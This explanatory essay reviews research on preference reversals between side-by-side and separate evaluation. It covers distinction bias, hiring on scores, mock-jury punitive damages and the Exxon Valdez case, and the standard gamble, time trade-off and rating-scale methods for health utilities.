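If so, some of the evidence for scale compatibility needs to be re-examined. In Alós-Ferrer's experiment, for example, the students who ranked bets instead of pricing them also saw six bets at a time instead of one, which could be why their answers matched their choices better.

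Other experiments found reversals even though they did not vary whether people saw the options together or separately. People saw delayed payments one at a time whether they rated or priced them. They saw both bets together whether they filled in probabilities or prizes, and both road-safety programmes together whether they chose or matched.

Hsee and colleagues add an example from Nowlis and Simonson (1997), who showed people several products together. People who had to choose one tended to favour cheap products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 didn't reduce the reversal. This isn't surprising if microwave prices are already easy to evaluate, but it means that evaluability can't have produced the reversal.

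The evaluability hypothesis also does not clearly predict the direction of the result with gambles. Hsee and colleagues see no reason why a probability would be particularly hard to evaluate alone. If the prize is harder to evaluate, comparing two gambles should make the prize count for more and favor the high-variance gamble. But Schmeltzer and colleagues found that comparison favored the low-variance gamble. Their result fits the hypothesis only if people find probabilities harder to evaluate alone than prizes.

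*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* supports the opposite conclusion from Schmeltzer and colleagues. It found that choosing and valuing seem to involve very different mental processes even when the experiment minimizes the differences between the tasks. The standard gamble reversal most plausibly has both causes, a view Hsee and colleagues share.

### Easy to judge but hard to justify

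When two options differ on two features, a reversal isn't enough to tell which feature changed in importance. The salaries for the programmers fit two explanations. Comparison may make people notice experience, so that it is worth $8,000 side by side and $100 alone, while grades are worth $6,000 either way. Or comparison may make people disregard grades, so that they are worth $1,000 side by side and $8,900 alone, while experience is worth $3,000 either way.

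Li and Hsee (2019, *Beyond preference reversal*) avoided this problem by using options that differed on only one feature. An experimenter can then compare the gap between the two options' ratings in each mode, and see directly whether the feature counts for more or less when people judge the options side by side.

Li and Hsee argue that whether a feature matters more in joint or separate evaluation depends on its justifiability as well as its evaluability. A feature is justifiable if people believe they should base their decision on it. Whether an applicant for a programming job has written 100 or 200 programs is relevant but hard to evaluate, so it should matter more in joint evaluation. Whether the applicant belongs to a minority group that faces discrimination is easy to notice, but most people think it shouldn't affect the decision, so Li and Hsee predict that it will matter more in separate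 evaluation. An employer comparing two applicants who differ only in this respect can see that nothing else could justify preferring one of them, while an employer who sees only one applicant can mark that person down without noticing why.

Four experiments supported both predictions. One took place in a natural setting, and another varied evaluability and justifiability independently. The second prediction is the more important addition because the original evaluability hypothesis does not explain why an easily evaluated feature would lose influence when people compare options.

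It also revives an older explanation of the neighbours' dispute. In 1998, Bazerman and two other colleagues suggested that people want to be treated equally but think they should take the larger payoff, and that judging a settlement alone gives them more freedom to do what they want. Hsee and colleagues found this idea appealing for disputes about fairness, but objected that it is often hard to say in advance which feature people want to consider and which they think they should. Grades and programming experience, for instance, are hard to classify this way. The idea also doesn't explain why telling people the usual range of distortion would remove a reversal.

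Both explanations predict the same result in the neighbour example. A payoff of $600 is hard to evaluate alone, and many people would be embarrassed to give up $100 just to stop a neighbour from getting more. An experimenter could separate the explanations by fixing a person's own payoff at $500 and varying only whether the neighbour gets $500 or $700. If people objected less to the neighbour's extra $200 when they saw both settlements, the reason couldn't be difficulty in evaluating their own payoff, which would be the same in both.

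## Is side-by-side judgment a better guide than judging an option alone?

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that comparing options side by side can lead people to pick the one that makes them less happy. In its example, someone chooses between an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. The extra $10,000 is easy to see when she compares the offers. After she takes a job, she receives one salary and rarely thinks about the other, but if she took the tedious job, she is bored every day.

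People usually choose between options side by side (joint evaluation) but then experience the chosen one more or less on its own (separate evaluation). If they don't allow for this change, they will overestimate how different the two options would feel when experienced alone. Hsee and Zhang call this error distinction bias.

### Differences of quantity and of kind

Hsee and Zhang build on the evaluability hypothesis. They think most features fall somewhere between impossible and perfectly easy to evaluate alone, so when people see only one value, a graph of their happiness against that value usually looks like a step. It jumps at a reference point, such as zero, and is nearly flat on either side. When people see several values together, the graph rises steadily.

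People should overpredict a difference wherever the side-by-side graph is steeper, which happens when both values are on the same side of the reference point. Hsee and Zhang call this a difference of quantity, and an example is winning $2,000 or $4,000 in a casino. People shouldn't overpredict the difference between winning $1,000 and losing $1,000, because those values are on opposite sides of the reference point and so differ in kind. The reference point depends on what a person knows. An investor who knows that the average return on shares was 11 percent may see returns of 2 and 20 percent as different in kind, although both are gains.

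In the first test, 249 students imagined that they had compiled a book of their own poems and were selling it on campus. Some considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. The others imagined only one figure and rated how they felt.

| Copies sold | Saw all four figures | Saw one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
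| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four sales figures expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. Among those who saw only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points and could have been due to chance. Students who saw all four predicted too small a change between no sales and 80, which is a difference in kind.

However, nobody sold any books, so the experiment compares imagining four outcomes together with imagining one alone. Students who rated all four outcomes on one scale may also have spread out their ratings to show which outcomes were better. If so, a rating of 3.34 for 80 sales might mean "much worse than 240" rather than "unhappy".

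When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, from A to D, the two sets of ratings were almost the same. They had predicted this because students can easily evaluate a grade alone. But students also know the other grades without seeing them, so the result doesn't rule out the objection about the scale.

The second test used real experiences. Some of the 360 students predicted how they would feel after reading 10 or 25 negative words, such as "hatred", or 10 or 25 positive ones, such as "love". Others read one of the lists and reported how they felt.

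| List | Predicted, after seeing all four options | Reported, after reading one list |
|---|---|---|
| 25 negative words | 3.33 | 4.64 |
| 10 negative words | 4.00 | 4.62 |
| 10 positive words | 6.03 | 6.69 |
| 25 positive words | 6.73 | 6.27 |

The predictions were accurate about the difference between negative and positive words, but wrongly implied that list length would matter. Another group heard about only one list and predicted how they would feel after reading it. Their predictions resembled the real experiences, so the errors came from comparing the lists rather than from predicting.

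### Choosing the larger chocolate

If people overpredict only the effects of differences in quantity, they should sometimes give up something that matters for something that doesn't. Hsee and Zhang tested this with 243 students in China. Students could write about a failure of their own while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some chose for themselves. Others chose for fellow students who would never learn of the other option, with instructions to make them as happy as possible. In both groups, 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate.

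Other students did one of the tasks without choosing it. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a success rated their overall experience 2.41, and those who wrote about a failure rated it −0.71. Most people who chose for others had therefore picked the worse experience. The table compares their predictions about each part of the experience with what these students reported.

| | Failure | Success | 15 g chocolate | 5 g chocolate |
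|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted after seeing both options | −0.58 | 2.13 | 2.67 | 0.47 |
| Reported after experiencing one | −2.23 | 2.29 | 1.65 | 1.94 |

Hsee and Zhang conclude that the larger chocolate brought no extra happiness. But everyone in the second row who ate the larger chocolate was also writing about a failure, which may have reduced their enjoyment of it. To find out whether size affects happiness, an experimenter would have to give both sizes to people doing the same task.

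The predictions don't fully explain the choices either. The predictions for the two parts add up to 2.60 for the success option and 2.09 for the failure option, yet most people chose the failure. People needn't add the parts, and averages can hide what the majority thinks. Still, some may have chosen the larger chocolate because taking more seemed sensible. In another study Hsee and Zhang describe, most people chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small heart-shaped one, although most said they would enjoy the heart more. To check whether something similar had happened with the success and failure options, they asked 33 more students which option would make others happier, and 66 percent named the failure with the larger chocolate. So people did mispredict the overall experience, but it is less clear that they did so because they exaggerated the effect of size.

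Hsee and Zhang report a similar result with pictures paired with noises. People who compared samples preferred a picture of an ugly adult with a 72-decibel noise to a picture of a cute baby with a 78-decibel noise. But among people who experienced only one combination, those who got the baby and the louder noise were happier.

### A mixed replication

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the poem-book and word experiments with 824 people recruited online. As in the original poem-book experiment, people who saw all the sales figures overpredicted the differences between 80, 160 and 240 sales, but not the difference between none and 80.

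The word results did not replicate, since people who compared the tasks didn't consistently overpredict the effect of a longer list. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this study as the only replication of the 2004 work and describes the outcome as mixed.

Participants in the replication copied and pasted the words, whereas the original students read them. Copying 25 words is more of a chore than copying 10, so people may not have expected a longer list of pleasant words to make them happier. That could explain why the result didn't replicate without refuting the theory. The poem-book result did replicate, but it is about imagined sales, so the evidence that people mispredict real experiences now depends mainly on the chocolate and noise experiments, which Anvari and colleagues didn't repeat.

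### Hiring on scores instead of gender

In many decisions, the aim is to find the best option by some outside standard, and how it feels to live with the result matters less. Comparing options side by side can help with these decisions. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, published as a journal article in 2016, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested whether comparing candidates makes employers rely less on gender.

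Students playing employees did two rounds of either a maths task (adding two-digit numbers) or a word-search puzzle. Another 554 students played employers and earned $1 for each correct answer their employee gave in the second round. Employers could hire an employee they were shown or take one at random from the pool. They knew the gender and first-round score of each employee they were shown, and that the average score was 10. Some employers saw one employee, who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10.

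Knowing a candidate's gender did not help employers pick a good employee, because men and women did about equally well and first-round scores predicted second-round scores equally well for both. The table shows how often employers hired a woman who had scored 10 in maths and a man who had scored 9.

| | Woman who scored 10 | Man who scored 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw one employee | 44% | 65% |
| Saw both | 57% | 3% |

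Employers who saw both employees had three options instead of two, so we would expect them to hire each employee less often. The extra option can't explain why they hired the woman more often, and its effect is too small to explain the fall from 65 to 3 percent. Across the maths and word tasks, about 51 percent of employers who saw one employee hired a below-average performer, compared with 8 percent of those who saw two. The ranking reversed only in maths, because employers in the word task paid attention to scores whether they saw one employee or two.

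In a control experiment, Bohnet and colleagues told employers the candidate's second-round score, on which the employers' pay depended. Employers who saw only one candidate, an average performer in maths, hired her 41 percent of the time if she was a woman and him 35 percent of the time if he was a man. This suggests that employers in the main experiment were mistaken about how well women would do, rather than averse to hiring them for maths.

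Bohnet and colleagues give two possible reasons why comparison helped. It may make people reason more carefully and rely less on stereotypes. It also gives them more information, since a man with a low score and a woman with a higher one are both evidence against the stereotype.

They model the effect of the extra information. An employer predicts an employee's second score from a weighted average of the first score and her belief about how well people of that gender do. Suppose she initially believes that men average 11 and women 9. She then expects a woman who scored 10 to score below 10 next time, while she expects a random draw to score 10. If she cares only about the expected score, she will hire this woman only if she comes to believe that women average more than 10. Seeing one man score one point below average would have to reverse her belief, even though maths scores typically varied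 by about 3 points. This could happen only if she had been very unsure of the belief. A cautious employer would need less persuading, since an employee with a known score is less risky than a random draw. Even so, the extra information seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Every pair in the experiment differed in both score and gender, so employers always had a good reason to prefer one employee. The experiment doesn't show what employers do when two candidates have equal scores, or when each has a different strength and the employer can decide which one matters. Li and Hsee's work on justifiability suggests that comparison would also reduce bias between candidates who differ only in their group.

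### Ten cards or thirteen

Comparison also helps when one option contains everything in the other and more. *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (List, 2002) studied this with two packages of baseball cards. One had ten valuable cards, and the other had ten valuable cards plus three less valuable ones. Inexperienced traders would pay more for the ten cards when they saw only one package, but more for the thirteen when they saw both. Experienced traders also reversed their ranking, but less strongly. These results come from the summary in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018), as quoted in Conversable Economist's blog post of the same name (2018).

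This resembles the dinnerware study, but it is a clearer case because a buyer can resell or ignore three cheap cards, whereas broken saucers are a nuisance. The traders who saw both packages were therefore right to value the larger one more. Knowing the market reduced the mistake but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that even experts can benefit from comparing options.

### Hidden features and exaggerated ones

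Sunstein argues that neither way of judging is reliable in general. People judging an option alone may ignore an important feature because they can't evaluate it. When they compare options side by side, they may give too much weight to a feature because the difference is easy to see, even if it hardly affects their lives.

One of his examples compares a dictionary that has 20,000 entries and a torn cover with a like-new one that has 10,000 entries. People pay more for the intact dictionary when they see only one of the two, and more for the larger dictionary when they see both. Seeing both doesn't necessarily lead to a better judgment. Marginal Revolution's post on the paper (2018) points out that the larger dictionary may usually be worse, because it is heavier and finding a word in it takes longer. The extra entries help only someone who looks up words that the smaller dictionary leaves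 out.

The same doubt applies to the CD changers. A distortion figure of 0.003 percent is clearly better than one of 0.01 percent, but most buyers don't know whether they could hear the difference. Telling them the usual range, as Hsee did, shows how a machine compares with others on the market, but not what they will hear.

Sellers can exploit the weaknesses of both kinds of judgment. If customers see only one product, a seller can draw attention to a strength they can evaluate, such as an intact cover, and describe a weakness in terms they can't evaluate. If customers compare products, the seller can advertise a large difference that doesn't matter. Marginal Revolution gives the hypothetical example of a company that advertises a screen with 1.073 billion colours against a competitor's 16.7 million, but says little about its battery, which lasts six hours instead of eight.

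One Marginal Revolution blogger would still rather have full information and trust himself to decide what is important, though he admits that this may be bias. Someone who sees both options can in principle imagine having only one, while someone who sees only one can't imagine an alternative she knows nothing about. But people don't seem to imagine having only one option unless prompted. The students choosing chocolates for others knew that the recipients would never learn of the alternative, and most still chose the worse experience for them.

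Sunstein thinks "global evaluation", which considers a much wider range of relevant options and features, would often be better than judging an option alone or side by side with another. A single rival can make an ordinary option look excellent or terrible, and a wider range makes this less likely. However, he accepts that global evaluation often isn't feasible.

### Which mode to use

Sunstein concludes that whether to judge options side by side or alone depends on the goal. One can usually decide by asking what information each approach adds and whether someone will experience the outcome alongside the alternatives or on its own.

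Hsee and Zhang describe a man shopping for expensive speakers. He liked the look of one pair and found the other ugly, but the ugly pair sounded slightly better when he compared them in the shop. He bought the ugly pair, and its appearance soon annoyed him so much that he moved it to the basement. Comparing the pairs had let him hear a difference that he would probably never notice at home, where he would hear only one pair but see it every day.

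Hsee and Zhang suggest that a shop could put the two pairs of speakers in separate rooms. The customer would listen to one pair, write down his overall impression, take a break and then listen to the other. They expect this to produce better choices than switching between the pairs with a remote control, but they didn't test it.

Side-by-side judgment is sometimes a better guide because people will go on comparing after they choose. Someone buying a dress for a party should compare it with other dresses, because the guests will. Buyers of the baseball cards should compare the packages because they will then see that one contains three extra cards, which they can sell whether or not they remember the smaller package. An admissions officer should also compare applicants, because she is looking for the most able students.

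The test is harder to apply when the person choosing isn't the one who experiences the outcome. Sunstein describes people considering donations to a programme that detects skin cancer in farm workers and a fund that protects dolphins' breeding grounds. When they saw only one cause, they expected more satisfaction from helping the dolphins and would give about the same amount to either. When they saw both, they expected more satisfaction from helping the farm workers and would give them far more. A charity that wants each donor to feel good about a single gift might learn more from the separate answers. But a donor who wants to do the most good should compare the causes, because the farm workers' need for treatment doesn't depend on which other causes she considers.

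## Why do mock jurors agree about outrage and disagree about dollars?

Punitive damages are money that a court makes a defendant pay as punishment, in addition to compensating the plaintiff. In the United States a jury often decides the amount, and lawyers are not allowed to tell jurors what juries awarded in other cases.

Jurors therefore judge each case in separate evaluation and have to answer in dollars. To see how people handle this, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, surveyed jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas. The survey used 28 scenarios about firms whose products had injured someone, and each scenario mentioned the firm's annual profit.

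One group of mock jurors rated the firm's behaviour from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 6 ("absolutely outrageous"). A second group rated how severely the firm should be punished, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely severely). A third group said how much the firm should pay in punitive damages, with no upper limit.

Juries have several members, whose individual quirks might cancel out. The researchers therefore used a computer to sort people into simulated juries of six or twelve and took each jury's median answer as its verdict. Sunstein (2024) recounts in *The outrage heuristic* that one jury's ratings of outrage and punishment predicted another jury's ratings of the same cases well, but its dollar awards predicted the other jury's awards poorly. He says that juries giving a case 4 points might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, while juries giving a case 6 points might award $1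 million, $10 million or $100 million. So a jury that thinks a firm behaved terribly can award less than a jury that thinks another firm behaved only fairly badly.

The computer also assembled juries that were all male, all female, all rich, all poor, all white or all African-American. Their ratings hardly differed. Their dollar awards didn't differ systematically either, because awards varied so much within every group. These cases all involved personal injury, so the result doesn't show that rich and poor people would agree about, say, environmental damage.

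### From outrage to dollars

The researchers explain the pattern with a simple formula:

punitive damages = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor.

The first two terms give a person's punitive intent, or how much punishment she thinks the firm deserves. The translation factor converts that intent into dollars. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) reports that the formula predicted the awards for the 28 scenarios quite accurately. A small group of Princeton students rated the severity of each harm without knowing what had caused it, so outrage at the firm couldn't have influenced their ratings.

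People have no shared idea of what factor to use when translating outrage into dollars. Psychologists had the same problem when they asked people to put numbers on the brightness of lights or the loudness of noises. If the scale has no upper limit and the experimenter gives no reference value (called a modulus), one person may call a noise 10 and another may call it 500. People agree much more when they are told that a certain noise counts as 100, or when the scale has an upper limit and verbal labels. The outrage and punishment scales had a limit and labels, but the dollar scale had neither.

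Suppose three jurors agree completely about how much punishment three firms deserve, but have different ideas of what a point of punishment is worth in dollars. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Points | Juror A: $50,000 a point | Juror B: $500,000 a point | Juror C: $5 million a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest case | 1 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Middle case | 3 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
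| Worst case | 6 | $300,000 | $3 million | $30 million |

Each juror awards six times as much in the worst case as in the mildest. But if Juror C decides the mildest case and Juror A the worst, the firm that behaved best pays $5 million and the one that behaved worst pays $300,000. All three jurors would agree that the worst firm should pay more. The reversal appears only between different jurors' verdicts, and no individual juror has reversed a preference.

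Anyone who had all nine awards could correct for this by dividing each award by that juror's total. The three cases would then get 10, 30 and 60 percent from every juror. A court can't do this because a jury normally decides only one case. If it awards $3 million, nobody can tell whether it was very angry or merely thinks in large sums.

Juror A and Juror C might both say "severe punishment" but disagree about how much a firm should suffer. The rating scale wouldn't show this disagreement, and the experiment can't fully exclude it because punitive intent has no units of its own. But Sunstein and colleagues report that the sum a plaintiff asks for has a large influence on the award. If jurors had firm convictions about the right amount, the request shouldn't move them so much.

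The firm's size also strongly affected awards. Scale compatibility might be part of the reason, since the firm's profit and the award are both in dollars. An equally plausible reason is that people think it takes more money to punish a richer firm.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, extend the argument to surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a public good such as a lake. They think mock jurors and survey respondents both use dollars to express how strongly they feel. This would explain why the amounts vary so much between people, while the average amounts agree closely with ratings of the same issues. It would also explain why the number of birds hardly affected people's offers in the oil-pond study, if every version made people imagine the same sad scene.

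### What happens when jurors talk

The simulated jurors never met, but in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had about 3,000 jury-eligible people record a private judgment and then discuss the case in groups of six until they agreed on a verdict. Some verdicts were punishment ratings, this time from 0 to 8, and others were amounts of money.

Discussion made the ratings more extreme. When the median juror's rating was 4 or more, the group usually settled on a higher one. For example, jurors were angry about a badly built yacht on which a man had nearly drowned, and talking about it made them angrier. When the median was below 4, the group usually settled on a lower rating, as with a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped suddenly.

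Dollar awards went up after discussion, a change called the severity shift. They rose whether they started high or low, though high awards rose most. In the yacht case, the median award was $450,000 for individuals and $1 million for juries. In 27 percent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest amount any member had proposed beforehand. In one extreme example, a jury agreed on $15 million after its members had privately proposed $200,000, $300,000, $2 million, $10 million, $10 million and $10 million, a median of $6 million.

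Averaging could explain part of the increase. A few very large proposals raise the average well above the median, so a jury that awarded the average would give more than its median member wanted. But some verdicts were higher than any member's proposal, which averaging can't produce. Juries whose members started far apart also shifted no more than juries whose members roughly agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one extreme juror pulls the others up.

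Deliberation doesn't give jurors the missing modulus either. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book that brings together some twenty of these experiments, lists among the book's main findings that discussion made awards both larger and more variable. Simulated juries may therefore disagree less than deliberating juries would.

### Bad for a fraud, ordinary for an injury

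*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2002) argues that even one person's verdicts are often not in a sensible order, which the translation factor alone can't explain. Sunstein and colleagues use the term "judgment reversal" for cases where people make judgments that each seem right separately, but feel a need to change or reverse them when they see them together.

They explain these reversals by "category-bound" thinking. When people judge a case alone, they compare a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries. Suppose a juror gives one fraud 5 points out of 6 because she thinks it is about as bad as fraud gets, and gives an injury 3 because she thinks it is fairly ordinary for an injury. If she then considers them together, she may decide that hurting someone's body is worse than taking their money, and give the injury 5 points and the fraud 4. (These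 numbers are also invented.) People in Hsee's gift study also judged the scarf and the coat each against its own category.

Sunstein and colleagues tested this on punitive damages and on surveys about public goods. People ranked cases consistently when all involved the same kind of harm. But they judged a case differently when they saw it by itself than when they had to compare it with one involving another kind of harm.

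The shift can occur in punitive intent, before anyone thinks about money. Better ways of turning ratings into dollars would therefore not remove it.

Government penalties seem to have the same defect. Sunstein and colleagues found that each US agency's fines generally made sense by themselves. More serious violations of workplace safety rules, for instance, drew larger fines. But they found what they call anomalies across agencies. Officials who set penalties for one kind of offence rarely look at the penalties for others, and no group has much reason to campaign for a consistent system.

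The answer people give after comparing unlike cases may not be the right one. In their reply *Is incoherence outrageous?*, Sunstein and colleagues report that the legal scholar Mark Kelman questioned the importance of coherence and suggested that people often judge better without a global perspective. They had themselves conceded that a coherent system can be a bad one, and that people agree less about how to rank different kinds of harm than about cases of the same kind. They quote Justice Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines didn't rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve. He said that if you asked your friends to make such a list, their lists wouldn't match.

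A juror who changes her mind after seeing the second case rejects her own earlier judgment, without being told which kind of harm is worse. That makes the finding harder to dismiss than a difference between two groups of jurors.

### Do real juries behave like this?

Mock jurors read a short description and name an imaginary sum, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and arguments and know that someone will have to pay. Real jurors have also often just decided how much compensation the plaintiff should get, and that figure could serve as the modulus that people in the experiments lacked.

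Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells took up this difference in *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, a commentary published with the 2002 article. They considered incoherence a serious charge, since it would turn the law into a lottery, but they compared the experiments with data on actual awards, which they presented as more orderly. Sunstein and his co-authors called the commentary a "mixed verdict" on their claims, but replied that they had few significant disagreements with it and saw the data as consistent with their findings.

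The two sides may both be right, because they measured different things. Court records contain one verdict per case, so researchers can use them to check whether awards rise with the harm, but they need experiments that give the same case to many juries to check whether juries agree. Suppose compensation ranges from $10,000 to $10 million, and every jury sets punitive damages between a third of the compensation and three times as much. If compensation and the ratio of punitive damages to compensation are both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between compensation and punitive damages on that scale is about 0.95. Punitive damages would closely follow compensation in the court records, yet one jury could still award nine times as much as another in the same case.

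Real juries may not differ as much as mock juries do, because the experiments left out information that might make awards more consistent. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people use an unfamiliar scale than about how far apart two real verdicts would be. Court records are also limited, because they include only disputes that reached a verdict, and the parties settle many others.

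### The Exxon Valdez case

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled oil. A jury awarded some of the victims $287 million in compensation and ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, which an appeals court cut to $2.5 billion. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reduced the punitive damages again, to $507 million, as Sebok (2008) reports in *The Lessons of the Supreme Court’s Recent Decision Granting a Huge Victory*. That amount matched the total compensation for the spill, including money paid outside the jury's award. The Court limited punitive damages in federal maritime cases to one dollar for each dollar of compensation.

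Justice David Souter complained in his opinion of "the stark unpredictability of punitive awards". But in footnote 17, he declined to rely on a set of mock-jury experiments because Exxon had paid for part of the research. The footnote listed, among other work, the severity-shift study and an article reporting the 1998 results. Critics said Souter had disclaimed these studies but adopted their approach, according to the ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*.

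Krimsky, writing about conflicts of interest in research, says that Exxon began funding work on litigation after it lost at trial, then cited that work in its appeal. Exxon stood to gain from evidence that juries are erratic. That is a good reason to want independent experiments and to ask whether the choice of design favoured the sponsor (for instance by leaving out things that help real jurors), but it isn't evidence that the results are false. Kahneman and colleagues had noted that answers often scatter on scales without an upper limit, and that part of their explanation comes from research on light and sound unrelated to oil spills. Exxon also had no obvious use for the finding that ordinary people share a sense of what deserves punishment. Sunstein's 2024 article defends the same conclusions, but it reviews the original series of papers and adds no new experiment.

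In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) object to how the Court used their data. The Court accepted that empirical studies undercut much of the criticism of punitive damages, but it worried about predictability because the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was high and variable in figures that Eisenberg and colleagues had published. The researchers call this an artifact and say that their findings support neither the worry nor a wide use of the one-to-one limit.

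The ratio of punitive damages to compensation can vary widely even when every jury follows the same predictable rule. If every jury set punitive damages at $100,000 plus half of the compensation, a plaintiff with $10,000 in compensation would get $105,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 10.5. A plaintiff with $1 million in compensation would get $600,000, a ratio of 0.6.

### Could courts reduce the scatter?

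A one-to-one limit makes awards more alike. Suppose compensation is $300,000 in each of the three cases in the earlier table. Juror A's awards don't change, while Juror B's and Juror C's all become $300,000, so the largest gap between jurors shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 6. But Jurors B and C now impose the same punishment on the firm that behaved best and the firm that behaved worst. Their awards no longer reflect the moral ranking, which is the part of the judgment the jurors agreed on.

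Giving jurors a reference case would preserve their ranking of cases. A judge could describe a past case, say what the firm paid, and ask whether the present firm should pay more or less. If this works as it does for loudness, jurors should convert outrage into dollars at more similar rates. The choice of case would then matter a great deal, because a case with a large award would raise all the verdicts that followed. The amount the plaintiff requests already has a similar effect, and the plaintiff has a strong incentive to make it large. Reference cases of a single kind would also not stop jurors from judging a case only against others of its kind, while a wider selection would force them to compare different kinds of cases, on which people agree less.

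Courts could instead ask juries only for a rating and convert it into dollars with a fixed table. At $500,000 a point, a jury that rates a case 4 and another that rates it 5 would award $2 million and $2.5 million. This would limit juries to the task they seem to do consistently. Someone would still have to decide what a point is worth, and people in the experiments seemed to have no shared view of that. The table would also need to account for a firm's size if fines are meant to hurt large and small firms equally. Deliberation would still push ratings towards the extremes, and jurors would still give a fraud a high rating if it was bad compared with other frauds.

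Economists have a way to avoid the translation altogether, by calculating punitive damages from the harm and the chance that the victim recovers anything. If a firm causes losses of $100,000 and only half of its victims win compensation, it should pay $200,000 each time it loses, so that on average it pays for all the harm it does. Punitive damages would then be $100,000. (Sunstein writes that they should be twice the compensation in this situation, but then the firm would pay $300,000 each time and one and a half times the harm on average.)

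Most people don't adjust punishment for the chance of detection, as the economists' formula requires. Sunstein describes an experiment in which different people judged the same wrongdoing with different chances of detection, and their awards hardly changed even when the researchers drew attention to those chances. In another experiment, a strong majority disapproved of reducing penalties because detection was likely, and of raising them because it was unlikely. Jurors told to use the formula might apply it badly or resent the result.

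Sunstein and colleagues favour more comparison. They suggest that judges may be more consistent than juries because judges see many cases, though judges, being human, can be incoherent too. They also propose "coherence commissions" that would compare penalties across different areas of law and correct the worst anomalies. A commission could start without Breyer's complete list of crimes, using pairs of penalties that nearly everyone considers the wrong way round when they see them together, such as a heavier fine for the less serious offence.

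## Why do three standard methods give the same health state different values?

Mock jurors disagreed about how many dollars to award partly because they had no reference point. When health economists ask people how bad it is to live with an illness, they give them two reference points, 0 for being dead and 1 for full health. Each health state gets a number on this scale, called its utility. A state that people consider worse than being dead gets a negative number.

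Health services need such a scale to compare treatments that have different benefits. One drug may add a few years of life, while an operation may relieve pain without lengthening life at all. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures both benefits in the same unit, a year in full health:

QALYs = years lived × utility of the state of health.

Ten years in a state with a utility of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. Restoring someone in that state to full health for those ten years gains 3 QALYs, the same as three extra years of life in full health. NICE (2026), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, uses QALYs to compare new treatments with existing ones.

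A QALY calculation multiplies years by utility, so the utility number itself has to be right. If researchers only had to rank states of health, they could use any scale that put them in the right order.

### Three procedures

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman to imagine living for ten years with chronic back pain and then dying.

In the standard gamble, she compares this with a treatment that gives her ten years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. The interviewer varies p until she considers the two options equally good. The treatment's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p, so

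utility = p.

If she is indifferent when the treatment has an 85 percent chance of success, back pain has a utility of 0.85.

In the time trade-off, nothing is uncertain. She says how many years in full health would be exactly as good as ten years with back pain, and

utility = years in full health ÷ years in the state.

If she says seven years, the utility is 0.70.

The rating scale, also called a visual analogue scale, is a line from 0 (the worst health she can imagine) to 100 (the best). She marks where back pain belongs and where being dead belongs, and

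utility = (rating of the state − rating of dead) ÷ (rating of full health − rating of dead).

If she puts back pain at 64, dead at 10 and full health at 100, the utility is 54 ÷ 90, or 0.60.

The standard gamble and the time trade-off are both forms of matching, since the respondent fills in a probability or a number of years. Economists usually prefer them to the rating scale because she has to accept a risk or a shorter life in return for better health, whereas marking a line on a scale requires no sacrifice.

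### The usual order

The numbers in this example are invented, but the standard gamble usually gives the highest value and the rating scale the lowest. In 1982, Bombardier and colleagues found higher values with the standard gamble in almost every comparison, perhaps because people dislike gambling with their health.

The differences can be large. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) cites an experiment by Pinto-Prades and Abellán-Perpiñán in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure. The procedures should all give the same number for anyone who obeys expected utility theory.

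*Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that the time trade-off accounted for 40 percent of uses, the rating scale for 31 percent and the standard gamble for 29 percent. Someone who compares the value of kidney failure in one study with that of heart disease in another may therefore be comparing the methods as much as the illnesses.

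The usual order may not hold for very bad states. *A New Preference Reversal in Health Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades, 2007) describes a 1997 study by Robinson, Dolan and Williams in which most people rated some severe states above death. Many of the same people then chose death over ten years in one of these states. Their ratings therefore gave these states a positive value, while their choices implied a negative one. Of the people who reversed, 66 percent had put death at the bottom of the rating scale. They may have done so out of habit, and may also have ignored how long the state would last.

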